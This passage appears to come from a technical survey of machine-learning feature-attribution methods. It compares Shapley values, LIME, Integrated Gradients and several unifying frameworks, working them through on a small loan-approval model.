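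With three features, the six subsets in the middle all get the weight $\tfrac13$. To fit the loan model, write $\beta$ for the coefficient of collateral, which must equal that of the guarantor. The exact match at the two ends means that income's coefficient is $1-2\beta$. The squared errors on the six middle subsets then add up to

$$(1-2\beta)^2 + 8\beta^2,$$

which is smallest at $\beta = \tfrac16$. This is the Shapley value from the six orders.

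If every subset has the same finite weight, including the empty and full sets, the best fit becomes $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ with a constant of $-\tfrac14$. The three coefficients are called Banzhaf values, after a measure of power in voting. Each is a feature's added contribution averaged over all subsets of the other features. They add up to $\tfrac54$, but the prediction rises by only 1, so they don't satisfy completeness.

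A fit that gives more weight to copies near the original produces different coefficients again. If each removed feature halves a copy's weight, the coefficients are $(\tfrac89,\tfrac29,\tfrac29)$. Two people who run "a weighted linear fit" on the same eight numbers can therefore get different explanations only because they weighted the copies differently.

### Three choices and 26 methods

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, extended the shared form well beyond Shapley values and LIME. They described each method by three choices: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the results. The first choice is a function $F(x_S)$ that returns a prediction from only the features kept in the subset $S$. The second turns these predictions into one number $u(S)$ for each subset, which may be the prediction itself or its accuracy.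 The third turns these numbers into either a list of attributions or a set of important features.

They fitted 26 existing methods into this scheme, including these five:

| Method | Fills gaps with | Examines | Summarises by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | One prediction | Removing one feature at a time |
| RISE | Zeros | One prediction | Averaging over subsets that contain the feature |
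| LIME for images | Default values, such as grey | One prediction | Fitting a weighted linear model |
| Kernel SHAP | Values from random data rows | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Values from random data rows | Error over the dataset | Removing one feature at a time |

Occlusion and RISE come from work on images and look quite different in the original papers, but here they differ only in the last column. The permutation test, a much older way to measure how important a feature is to a model overall, uses the same removal rule as Kernel SHAP.

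The scheme also covers methods that return a set of features. One method searches for the smallest set that keeps the prediction high on its own. In the loan model, that set is income plus either collateral or guarantor, so a method that must return one set has to pick between two equally good answers. Another searches for a small set whose removal lowers the prediction, which in the loan model is income alone. Covert and colleagues point out that such methods tend to pick one feature from a correlated group, which can mislead people about the others.

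DeepLIFT and LRP are not among the 26 methods because neither runs the model on subsets of the features, although Lundberg and Lee had counted both as additive. Counterfactual explanations are also outside the scheme.

Two of the removal rules don't quite fit either, because $F(x_S)$ should depend only on the features in $S$. A blurred photograph of a mountain still shows that there is a mountain. LIME for tables has a subtler version of the problem. It replaces a removed category with a different one, so the removed feature's original value can still determine the prediction. For example, a loan applicant has income and no guarantor, and collateral is the removed feature. If the applicant had collateral, LIME fills in "none" and the model rejects the loan. If the applicant had none, LIME fills in "collateral" and the model approves it.

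The three choices don't always determine the explanation. L2X and REAL-X, which both select features with a trained network, have identical entries in all three columns but return different explanations. L2X trains its selecting and predicting networks together, so information about the answer can leak through the choice of features. REAL-X trains the predicting network first to prevent this.

### What happened when the grid was filled in

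Many combinations of the three choices had no existing method. Covert and colleagues implemented 80 combinations, 68 of them new, and compared them on three tasks. For one removal rule, they trained a second network to reproduce the original model's predictions from partial inputs, to use in place of the model when features were missing. They call this network a surrogate, but unlike LIME's linear model, it isn't meant to be simple.

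The first task was to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For 256 people, the Shapley and Banzhaf values were similar, while RISE's averaging method gave results very different from all the others. Among the removal rules, default values and uniformly random values gave the most unusual explanations. Because there were only 12 features, the researchers could also train a separate model for every subset and use the results as a reference. The stand-in network came closest on average, though it occasionally made large errors.

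They used handwritten digits to test a common way of scoring explanations. It deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's error grows, so it also requires a rule for deleting pixels. The table shows the scores of two Shapley explanations, averaged over 100 digits, and higher is better.

| Rule for deleting pixels in the test | Explanation that used zeros | Explanation that used the stand-in |
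|---|---|---|
| Set them to zero | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| Use the stand-in network | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Use a new model trained with missing pixels | 0.7 | 3.7 |

Each explanation won when the test removed pixels the same way the explanation had. The third test matches neither explanation exactly, but Covert and colleagues concede that it still favours methods like the stand-in, since both approximate the same ideal. The three-choice notation makes this overlap between test and explanation easy to notice. If a paper reports only a "deletion score", the choice of how to delete pixels may have determined which explanation won.

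The third task was to find genes that distinguish subtypes of breast cancer, using data from 510 patients and 100 randomly selected genes. The researchers trained new models on the genes that each method ranked highest. Combining the stand-in with Shapley values did best overall. This combination is close to SAGE, an existing method that applies Shapley values to a model's error over a whole dataset.

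### Splitting a prediction into terms

The methods' results are easier to compare if one first splits the value function into interactions. Give each set of features $T$ a term $m(T)$ such that

$$v(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} m(T), \qquad m(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\,v(L).$$

A term is the part of the value that appears only when all members of $T$ are present and that no smaller group accounts for. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends, or the Möbius transform of $v$. The loan model has three that are not zero:

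$$m(ab) = 1, \qquad m(ac) = 1, \qquad m(abc) = -1.$$

Income and collateral together produce an approval, and so do income and a guarantor. When removed features are set to zero, the terms are the coefficients of the loan polynomial, $ab + ac - abc$.

Most of the summaries above are averages of what a feature adds when it joins a group. A feature adds the term $T$ only if all the other members of $T$ are already in the group. Its share of the term is therefore the probability that they are, which depends on how the method picks the group.

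| Summary | Share of a term with $t$ members | Income, collateral, guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Add one feature to nothing | 1 if $t=1$, otherwise 0 | $(0,0,0)$ |
| Banzhaf value | $1/2^{t-1}$ | $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ |
| Shapley value | $1/t$ | $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$ |
| Fit that halves the weight per removal | $(\tfrac23)^{t-1}$ | $(\tfrac89,\tfrac29,\tfrac29)$ |
| Remove one feature (leave-one-out) | 1 | $(1,0,0)$ |

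For example, leave-one-out gives collateral all of $m(ab)$ and all of $m(abc)$, which cancel. The Shapley value gives it half of the first and a third of the second, which leaves $\tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$. Only the Shapley shares of a term always add up to the whole term, because one member of the group must arrive last and each is equally likely to. This is why the Shapley values satisfy completeness and the other summaries generally don't.

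All five rows are weighted linear fits without a penalty. Covert and colleagues proved this for leave-one-out by putting weight only on the full set and the sets that lack one feature, and for the first row by putting weight only on the empty set and the sets that contain one feature. So these methods share one form and differ only in their rule for sharing each term.

RISE is an exception because it averages the predictions for subsets that contain a feature without subtracting the predictions for subsets that don't. If it keeps each feature with probability one half, the loan applicant's scores are $(\tfrac34,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Part of the guarantor's $\tfrac12$ comes from the term $ab$, which doesn't include the guarantor. If the application form had a fourth field that the model ignored, RISE would give that field $\tfrac38$, the average prediction over all subsets.

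Some researchers would accept a score like this. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that completeness and the rule that unused features get zero are too restrictive. They keep only linearity, define attributions for simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and build up other models from those. In their two-feature example, a feature's score is the average prediction when that feature is fixed and the other takes every value equally often. Applying the same method to the three loan features gives $(\tfrac34,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the same scores as RISE.

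### The terms depend on the removal rule

Statisticians have long used a similar split, called functional analysis of variance, to break a function into main effects and interactions. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) proved that the two splits coincide when the value function is the model's prediction. They classified explanations along two axes. The first is the rule for filling in removed features, which may use a fixed baseline, random values from the data, or random values that take the known features into account. The second is how strongly interactions influence the result, and it runs from adding one feature to nothing, through the Shapley value, to leave-one-out.

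The first axis matters because changing the rule changes the terms themselves. Suppose income, collateral and guarantor are independent and half of all applicants have each. If we fill the gaps with random applicants' values instead of zeros, the average prediction with nothing known is $\tfrac38$, and all seven terms for non-empty sets are nonzero. For example, $m(bc)$ changes from 0 to $-\tfrac18$. The Shapley values change from $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$ to $(\tfrac{11}{24},\tfrac1{12},\tfrac1{12})$ and add up to $\tfrac58$, the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

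Fumagalli and colleagues worked out when the rules agree. If the features are independent, drawing the random values conditional on the known features makes no difference. If the model is also linear in each feature separately, as the loan polynomial is, a fixed baseline at the features' averages gives the same answer. Here, that baseline would be an applicant with half an income, half the collateral and half a guarantor.

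The framework also covers explanations of a model as a whole. One of its value functions measures how much the prediction varies when only the features in $S$ vary, and another measures how well the model performs with those features. If the features are independent, the first value function splits into terms that are each the variance of one interaction. If they are correlated, the terms also include covariances between different interactions, so they no longer have a simple meaning.

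### One name for two calculations

Real features are rarely independent, and then the two random rules give different explanations under the same name. The interventional rule, also called marginal, draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The conditional rule draws them only from cases that match the known features:

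$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Consider the model $f = x_1$, with a second feature $x_2$ that always equals $x_1$. A fair coin toss determines their shared value, and we want to explain the prediction when both equal 1.

| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | $\tfrac12$ | 1 |
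| Both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the third row, because the conditional rule takes into account that $x_2$ determines $x_1$. The interventional Shapley values are $(\tfrac12, 0)$, while the conditional ones are $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. The conditional rule also produces an interaction term of $-\tfrac12$, which means that the features are redundant, even though the model uses only one of them. Leave-one-out now gives an awkward $(0,0)$, because either feature can replace the other. Covert and colleagues saw something similar on the handwritten digits, where removing single pixels with the stand-in network had almost no effect and produced mostly noise.

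"SHAP" can refer to either calculation. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional rule. To make the values easier to compute, they then assumed that the features are independent, which turns the conditional rule into the interventional one. Covert and colleagues note that the interventional rule became the default in the SHAP software. Two people can therefore both report SHAP values for the model above and disagree about whether $x_2$ matters.

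### Which rule is right?

Sundararajan and Najmi made the main case against the conditional rule. They argue that the Shapley axioms are about the value function, but people interpret them as guarantees about the model. Under one axiom, a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero. In the example above, $x_2$ never changes $f$, but it does change $v_{\text{cond}}$, so the axiom holds and the unused feature still gets $\tfrac14$. They found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but the conditional method gave all seven non-zero attributions.

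They also report that conditional values fail linearity, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models are not the sum of the attributions for each model. Their example is less convincing than the one about unused features. They explain $y^2$ using only $y$, $x$ using only $x$, and $y^2 + x$ using both features. The attributions to $y$ are 22.5, 0 and 13.25, and the first two don't sum to the third. But if all three explanations include both features, $y$ gets 11.25, 2 and 13.25, which is consistent with linearity. The apparent failure is another result of giving credit to correlated features that a model doesn't use.

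Critics of the interventional rule object that it runs the model on inputs that never occur. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, argues that a model's output at implausible combinations of features has little practical relevance. In the copying example, replacing $f = x_1$ with $2x_1 - x_2$ doesn't change the output on any input that can occur, since $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. But the interventional values change from $(\tfrac12,0)$ to $(1,-\tfrac12)$, entirely because the two models would give different outputs if the features differed. The conditional values stay at $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the interventional rule as overemphasising a model's algebraic structure at the expense of the statistical structure.

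Covert and colleagues offer a more formal argument for the conditional rule. If a model's output is a probability given all the features, then $F(x_S)$ should be the probability given only some of them, and the laws of probability relate the two. They proved that for any assumed distribution of the data, only the conditional average obeys those laws. The result is correct but doesn't by itself settle which rule to use, because a fixed baseline also obeys the laws if one assumes that every feature always has its baseline value. The argument favors the conditional rule only if one requires the real distribution. Covert and colleagues also acknowledge that people who want to know how a model calculates its predictions may prefer another rule.

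I think the disagreement is mostly about which question to answer, and the choice matters most in fairness audits. Suppose $x_2$ is a protected characteristic and $x_1$ is a postcode that reveals it. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor who sees an attribution of $\tfrac14$ for the protected characteristic will wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Covert and colleagues find the same number useful because it can expose a hidden influence that an attribution of 0 would conceal. Both are right about what the number means, so the auditor needs to know which rule produced it.

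The conditional rule is also much harder to compute. If no other row of the data shares any exact value with the input, which is typical of continuous measurements, any single feature identifies the row. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi found that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Treating nearby values as equal helps, but the attributions then depend on how close values must be to count as equal. *shapr* and the stand-in network estimate the conditional average in other ways. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard in the field, but also notes that the distribution is usually unknown and must be approximated.

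Even "interventional" methods differ in how they replace missing features. Kernel SHAP draws them all from the same row of data, while Quantitative Input Influence draws each from a different row. For the model $x_1x_2$ with the same two copied coins, the attributions add up to $\tfrac12$ under the first rule and $\tfrac34$ under the second, because mixing rows makes it less likely that both features equal 1.

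Sundararajan and Najmi propose returning to a single baseline, a method they call Baseline Shapley. They proved that it is the only method that satisfies a particular list of properties that refer to the model itself. They include giving unused features zero credit and, if the model never decreases in a feature, never lowering that feature's attribution when its value rises. Someone still has to choose the baseline, but Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as useful flexibility. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age, so that only changeable features receive credit. In the loan model, setting the baseline income to the approved applicant's income changes the Shapley values from $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$ to $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

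## Can one formula cover gradient methods and removal methods together?

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value gave the same answer, $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$, for the approved loan applicant, although they use different parts of the model. If removed features become zeros, the Shapley value depends only on the model's outputs for the eight possible applicants, while Integrated Gradients depends on the model's slopes along the line from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$. Between its two ends, every point on that line is an impossible applicant, such as one with 40% of an income. A formula that covers both kinds of method should show why they agreed here and when they will differ.

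### Changing the model where no applicant can be

At the point $(t,t,t)$, the slope of $a(b+c-bc)$ is $2t-t^2$ for income and $t(1-t)$ for both collateral and guarantor. Averaged over the line from $t=0$ to $t=1$, the slope is $\tfrac23$ for income and $\tfrac16$ for each of the other two.

Now replace $b$ with $b^2$. Because $0^2=0$ and $1^2=1$, the bank's decision stays the same for every applicant, and so do the Shapley values. But Integrated Gradients now gives income, collateral and guarantor

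$$\int_0^1 (t+t^2-t^3)\,dt=\tfrac{7}{12},\qquad \int_0^1 2t^2(1-t)\,dt=\tfrac16,\qquad \int_0^1 t(1-t^2)\,dt=\tfrac14.$$

Collateral keeps its $\tfrac16$, even though it is the only feature that the model uses differently, and $\tfrac1{12}$ moves from income to the guarantor. Higher powers have a larger effect, since with $b^k$ collateral gets $k/((k+1)(k+2))$, which shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows.

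| Formula for the same eight decisions | Shapley value | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| $a(b+c-bc)$ | $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$ | $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$ |
| $a(b^2+c-b^2c)$ | $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$ | $(\tfrac7{12},\tfrac16,\tfrac14)$ |
| $a(b^k+c-b^kc)$, very large $k$ | $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$ | close to $(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)$ |
| $a\cdot\max(b,c)$, slope split evenly at ties | $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ |

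### Taylor interactions

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, offer a formula that accounts for this. They expand the model as a Taylor series around the baseline $x'$, which writes it as a sum of terms

$$I(\kappa) = c_\kappa\prod_i (x_i-x'_i)^{\kappa_i}.$$

The exponents $\kappa_i$ are whole numbers, and the coefficient $c_\kappa$ comes from the model's derivatives at the baseline. A term that contains one feature is an independent effect, and a term that contains several is an interaction effect. Every attribution then has the form

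$$A_i=\sum_\kappa w_{i,\kappa}\,I(\kappa),$$

and the methods differ in the weights $w_{i,\kappa}$.

For a fixed baseline, a set's Harsanyi dividend, the interaction term from the previous section, is the sum of all Taylor terms that contain exactly the features in that set. The Taylor series therefore splits each dividend into separate terms. The dividend of income and collateral is 1 whether the model contains $ab$ or $ab^2$, but the Taylor terms differ.

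| Method | Share of a term |
|---|---|
| Shapley value | Equal shares for the features in the term |
| Integrated Gradients | In proportion to the exponents, $\kappa_i/\sum_j\kappa_j$ |
| Expected Gradients | The same, averaged over many baselines |
| Removing one feature | The whole term for each feature in it |
| Removing a patch of pixels | The whole term for each pixel in the patch, if the term contains any of them |

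The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both split $ab$ equally between income and collateral. For $ab^2$, Integrated Gradients gives collateral two thirds instead of half. Collateral therefore gets $\tfrac16$ more from this term than under the Shapley value, but $\tfrac16$ less from $-ab^2c$, so its total is the same under both methods.

The two methods agreed on the original loan model because they used the same all-zero baseline and the polynomial was linear in each feature, meaning every exponent in a term was 1. If the Shapley value had instead filled in missing features with values from random applicants, it would have given $(\tfrac{11}{24},\tfrac1{12},\tfrac1{12})$. With a shared baseline, linearity in each feature guarantees agreement but isn't necessary, because the methods also split a term such as $a^2b^2$ the same way.

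Deng and colleagues argue that the Shapley value may suit images better, because Integrated Gradients favours bright pixels. A two-pixel model shows how this can happen. Let $f=x^2y+xy^2$, with $x=3$, $y=1$ and a black baseline. The terms equal 9 and 3, and the larger term, $x^2y$, has the higher exponent on the brighter pixel, $x$. Integrated Gradients gives $(7,5)$, while the Shapley value gives $(6,6)$.

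#### Three principles for a fair split

Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should cover nearly all of the expansion, give no part of a term to features outside it, and hand out each term exactly once. By their count, six of the fourteen methods satisfy all three principles: the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, both versions of DeepLIFT, and DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values. The others fail in different ways:

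- **Too little of the model:** gradient times input, $\varepsilon$-LRP and Grad-CAM (a method that builds a heatmap from a late layer of an image network) use only first-order terms.
- **Credit to outsiders:** the $\alpha\beta$-rule, deep Taylor decomposition and patch removal give features part of interactions that don't involve them.
- **Credit handed out repeatedly:** removing one feature or one patch, and a variant that averages over replacement values, give the whole of an interaction to each participant.

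The verdict on gradient times input is questionable. The framework expands the model at the baseline, but this method takes its slopes at the input. In the loan model every slope at $(0,0,0)$ is zero, so the first-order terms would give $(0,0,0)$, whereas gradient times input gives $(1,0,0)$. With a zero baseline, the weight that reproduces the method is the exponent $\kappa_i$, because multiplying $x_i$ by the slope of $x_i^{\kappa_i}$ gives $\kappa_i x_i^{\kappa_i}$. With that weight, the method covers every term but counts most of them more than once. That would reverse Deng and colleagues' verdicts on two principles, the one they say the method fails and one they say it passes.

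Their table also gives DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients identical formulas, but the formula applies to a single layer for DeepLIFT and to the whole network for Integrated Gradients. The two-layer example from the section on gradient methods shows that the two methods can give different results once layers are stacked.

Deng and colleagues compared the formulas with actual attributions for seven methods. On small networks with sigmoid units, the average errors ranged from 0 to 2.69%. The comparison used only first- and second-order terms, and its baseline was the input with random noise added, so it provides little evidence about the long step from a black image to a photograph. The series may not converge over a long step, because a sigmoid's expansion around zero converges only for inputs between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. ReLU networks have no Taylor series across their kinks, so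 the theory covers only smooth approximations of them. LIME isn't among the fourteen methods.

Methods that satisfied all three principles also tended to do better on two existing tests. They usually predicted the effect of removing parts of an image more accurately, and their top-ranked pixels matched the labelled object slightly better on average. Deng and colleagues don't treat this as proof of faithfulness, because a network may not use the pixels that people expect.

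### Explanations as local fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, start from LIME's idea instead. They treat an explanation as a simple model $g$ that imitates $f$ on altered copies of the input:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\,\ell(f,g,x,\xi).$$

Here $\mathcal G$ is a class of simple models, $\xi$ is a random alteration drawn from the neighbourhood $\mathcal Z$, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch. A valid loss must average to zero exactly when $g$ matches $f$ on the whole neighbourhood. With linear $g$, the paper places eight methods in this form.

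| Method | How it alters the input | What $g$ must match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME, a continuous version of LIME | Add Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad, which averages noisy gradients | Add Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | Add vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiply by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Multiply by a number very close to 1 | Slopes |
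| LIME | Switch features off, with LIME's weights | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Switch features off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Single out one feature at a time | Drops in output |

The loss that matches slopes brings in the gradient methods. For Integrated Gradients, write the altered input as $\xi\odot x$, where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. The slope of $f(\xi\odot x)$ with respect to $\xi$ is $x\odot\nabla f(\xi\odot x)$, while the slope of $g(\xi)=w^\top\xi$ is always $w$. The $w$ with the smallest average squared distance from a varying quantity is that quantity's mean, so

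$$w = x\odot\mathbb E_\xi\big[\nabla f(\xi\odot x)\big],$$

which is Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. All features must share the same random number. If each feature had its own, the average would run over the whole cube instead of its diagonal, and the loan example would give $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$, the Banzhaf values.

Two rows of the table can describe the same explanation. C-LIME matches outputs and SmoothGrad matches slopes, but with enough samples they return the same weights. This follows from Stein's lemma, which turns an average of outputs multiplied by Gaussian noise into an average of slopes.

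Occlusion fits less naturally because, in its loss, $g$ approximates the drop in output when one feature is missing, rather than $f$ on the altered input.

Han and colleagues leave out Grad-CAM, FullGrad, DeepLIFT, LRP and two other methods that modify backpropagation, partly because an approximation of a function shouldn't change when someone rewrites the network without changing its outputs. They exclude LRP based on its general definition, but in the common case of ReLU networks, $\varepsilon$-LRP equals gradient times input, which they include.

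#### No free lunch

The framework's main theorem gives a lower bound on how badly a simple model must fail somewhere. Let $d(f,\mathcal G)$ be the smallest worst-case loss over all inputs that any model in $\mathcal G$ can achieve. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$. The proof finds the input where the explanation does worst and uses the line between it and the input being explained as the second neighbourhood.

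In the loan model, the best linear function in this sense is $-\tfrac13+\tfrac23a+\tfrac13b+\tfrac13c$. It is off by $\tfrac13$ for several applicants, and every other linear function is off by at least $\tfrac13$ for at least one applicant. The linear function with the Shapley values as coefficients and no constant gives $\tfrac23$ to an applicant who has only income, whom the bank rejects.

The theorem is correct but fairly weak. The second neighbourhood need not be small, so it may extend far beyond what a person would call local. The theorem also doesn't show that a rival method would do better there. It still justifies Han and colleagues' advice that people should specify a neighbourhood before they ask for the best explanation.

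*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses concepts from learning theory to make the stronger claim that a single explanation of one prediction gives no tangible information about the model unless we assume that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable. For example, the loan model and a model that approves everyone with an income both have gradient $(1,0,0)$ at $(1,1,1)$.

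#### Recovering a model that is already simple

To choose between methods, Han and colleagues test whether a method returns the model when the model is already simple. For a linear model on continuous data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the coefficients $w$ and pass. The other five fail because they return $w\odot x$, the coefficients multiplied elementwise by the input.

This test conflicts with Ancona and colleagues' example of the two investments because the test favours the bare slopes, which rank the smaller investment first. Both answers correctly describe the linear model. Han and colleagues trace the failure to a convention about which variable $g$ takes as input, and note that Integrated Gradients passes without the final multiplication by $x$.

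Switching features on and off has a more serious problem on continuous data. If $f(x)=\sin(wx)$ and $wx=\pi$, the output is 0 with or without the feature, so no choice of weights in the fit can recover $w$. Han and colleagues recommend on/off methods for binary features, and either added noise or the modified multiplicative methods for continuous ones. They found none of the eight methods suitable for features with several discrete values. Following this advice would rule out Integrated Gradients for the loan model, which would avoid the trouble with $b^2$.

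#### The experiments

Han and colleagues used 2,938 life expectancy records with 20 features and 9,871 credit applications with 24 features. They trained a linear or logistic model and three neural networks on each dataset, then explained 100 random test cases.

They first compared seven methods from a standard software library with the matching fits from their framework. For a network with three hidden layers, each method's explanations were closest to those from its own fit. The explanations also formed two clusters, one for SmoothGrad and the plain gradient and one for the remaining five methods. On the linear models, only SmoothGrad and the plain gradient recovered the coefficients, as the theory predicts.

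The last experiment altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest (or, in another version, highest) and measured how much the prediction changed. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when Gaussian noise was added. Results in Covert and colleagues' pixel-deletion tests also depended on how the pixels were altered.

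The life-expectancy task may have been too easy to show much beyond the difference between $w$ and $w\odot x$. Linear regression had a test error of $9.80\times10^{-5}$, compared with $8.23\times10^{-5}$ for the three-layer network. If the network was also close to linear, we would expect the difference between $w$ and $w\odot x$ alone to produce two clusters of methods.

### An attribution as an average of outputs

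Taimeskhanov and Garreau build their shared form from the box functions of the previous section, which equal 1 inside a box $R$ and 0 outside it. They let a measure $\mu_{j,x}$ determine the attribution to feature $j$:

$$A_j(x,\mathbf 1_R)=\mu_{j,x}(R).$$

A measure assigns a weight to every region of the input space, and here the weights may be negative. Sums of boxes can approximate any continuous model on the unit cube. If attributions are linear, and change only slightly when every output changes only slightly, then

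$$A_j(x,f)=\int f(y)\,d\mu_{j,x}(y).$$

Choosing a method now means choosing one measure for each feature. For ReLU networks, the integral becomes a finite sum over the regions where the network is linear, with the network evaluated at each region's centre of mass.

Their table of recovered methods has three rows. All fix feature $j$ at its observed value and average the model's output over the other features, but they draw those features differently:

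- from cases that match the observed $x_j$;
- each independently of all the others;
- together from the data, without regard to $x_j$. This gives partial dependence, an older method for plotting a model's average response to one feature.

The form also covers Shapley values with a fixed baseline. Each is a sum of outputs with positive and negative weights, so its measure puts weight on single points. For income in the loan example, these points are the eight applicants.

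Integrated Gradients, however, doesn't fit, because it can change enormously when the outputs barely change. Add a ripple to the loan model:

$$0.01\,\sin\!\big(10{,}000\,(b-c)\big).$$

It never changes an output by more than 0.01 and is zero along the line where $b=c$. But its slope on that line is 100 for collateral and $-100$ for the guarantor, so their Integrated Gradients scores change by those amounts. No finite measure can reproduce this behaviour for every model.

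Taimeskhanov and Garreau also prove that any method that is complete, linear and gives unused features zero must equal gradient times input plus a remainder, which is small if the model is nearly linear. The proof assumes a limit on how much an attribution can change relative to the largest change in the outputs. Integrated Gradients has the other three properties, but the ripple breaks this limit, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

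SmoothGrad fits the form, at least if the model accepts noisy inputs from outside the unit cube, because its average gradient equals a weighted average of the model's outputs by Stein's lemma. Gradient methods can therefore fit the form if they smooth the model enough first.

### Five choices without a formula

Sarpong and Commey cover more attribution methods than any of the three formulas above, but they classify methods instead of deriving them from one equation. They describe an attribution by five choices:

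| Choice | Question | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP |
| Reference | What is the prediction compared with? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | Which route leads from the reference to the input? | Integrated Gradients and its variants |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as local? | LIME, RISE, occlusion |
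| Conservation rule | What quantity passes backward through the network? | LRP, DeepLIFT |

They also point out that Integrated Gradients is the Aumann–Shapley value, an extension of the Shapley value that economists use to divide costs among continuous quantities. This fits the Taylor result. The Shapley value adds each feature in a single step, while the Aumann–Shapley value increases all the features together gradually, so the model's behaviour at intermediate values matters.

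The five choices don't specify a calculation. Sarpong and Commey turn them into a space in which every method has a position. They list value functions, baselines, paths and perturbations but omit the conservation rule, so no coordinate would distinguish LRP's $\varepsilon$-rule from its $\alpha\beta$-rule.

They conclude that when two methods make different choices, a disagreement between them reflects those choices and not the model. The loan example is a counterexample. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, both with a zero baseline, agree on the polynomial with $b$ but disagree on the one with $b^2$. Each method's choices stay the same and only the model changes, so the disagreement shows that the second model isn't linear in every feature.

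### GRALIS

Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, proposes both a shared template and a new method that combines coalitions (sets of features that are present) with gradients. The template is

$$A_i=\int_Q w(q)\,\Delta_i(q)\,d\mu(q),$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed measure on $Q$, which counts the options or measures length along a path.

| Method | What $q$ ranges over | Weight $w$ | Quantity $\Delta_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
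| Shapley value | Sets of other features | Shapley weight | Change in output when $i$ joins |
| Integrated Gradients | Points on the line | $x_i-x'_i$ | Slope |
| LIME | Altered copies | Fixed by the regression | Output on the copy |
| Grad-CAM without its final ReLU | Channels and positions | One over the number of positions | Slope times activation |

The Riesz representation theorem states that every continuous linear rule for turning such functions into numbers is a weighted integral of this kind. Fanale uses it to show that an attribution must have this form once $Q$ and $\Delta_i$ are fixed. The proof treats each feature separately and doesn't provide one $Q$ or one set of weights for all features.

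Taimeskhanov and Garreau rely on a closely related theorem, but Integrated Gradients fits only Fanale's version. Their integral must average the model's outputs, whereas Fanale's averages $\Delta_i$, which may already contain a gradient. Fanale's template can therefore include Integrated Gradients because part of that method's calculation is done inside $\Delta_i$.

Standard Grad-CAM still doesn't fit because its final step, discarding negative values, isn't linear. LIME fits if its penalty only shrinks the coefficients. If the penalty selects features, the selection depends on the model, and each selected set needs its own version of the formula.

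The new method considers every set $S$ of other features. It moves the features in $S$ and feature $i$ together from the baseline to the input, and averages the slope for $i$ along the way:

$$\frac1{Z_i}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\pi(S)\,(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x^{(S,t)}\big)\,dt.$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $x^{(S,t)}$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along, $\pi$ gives more weight to sets whose values are closer to the baseline, and $Z_i$ rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

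With equal $\pi$, the loan example gives $(\tfrac7{18},\tfrac5{36},\tfrac5{36})$, which adds up to only $\tfrac23$. The shortfall comes from the Taylor terms that multiply features together. For a product of $d$ features, the Shapley weights give each feature a share of $1/d$, and averaging $t^{d-1}$ along the shared path multiplies that share by another $1/d$. Each feature therefore gets $1/d^2$ of the term, and the $d$ features together get only $1/d$ of it.

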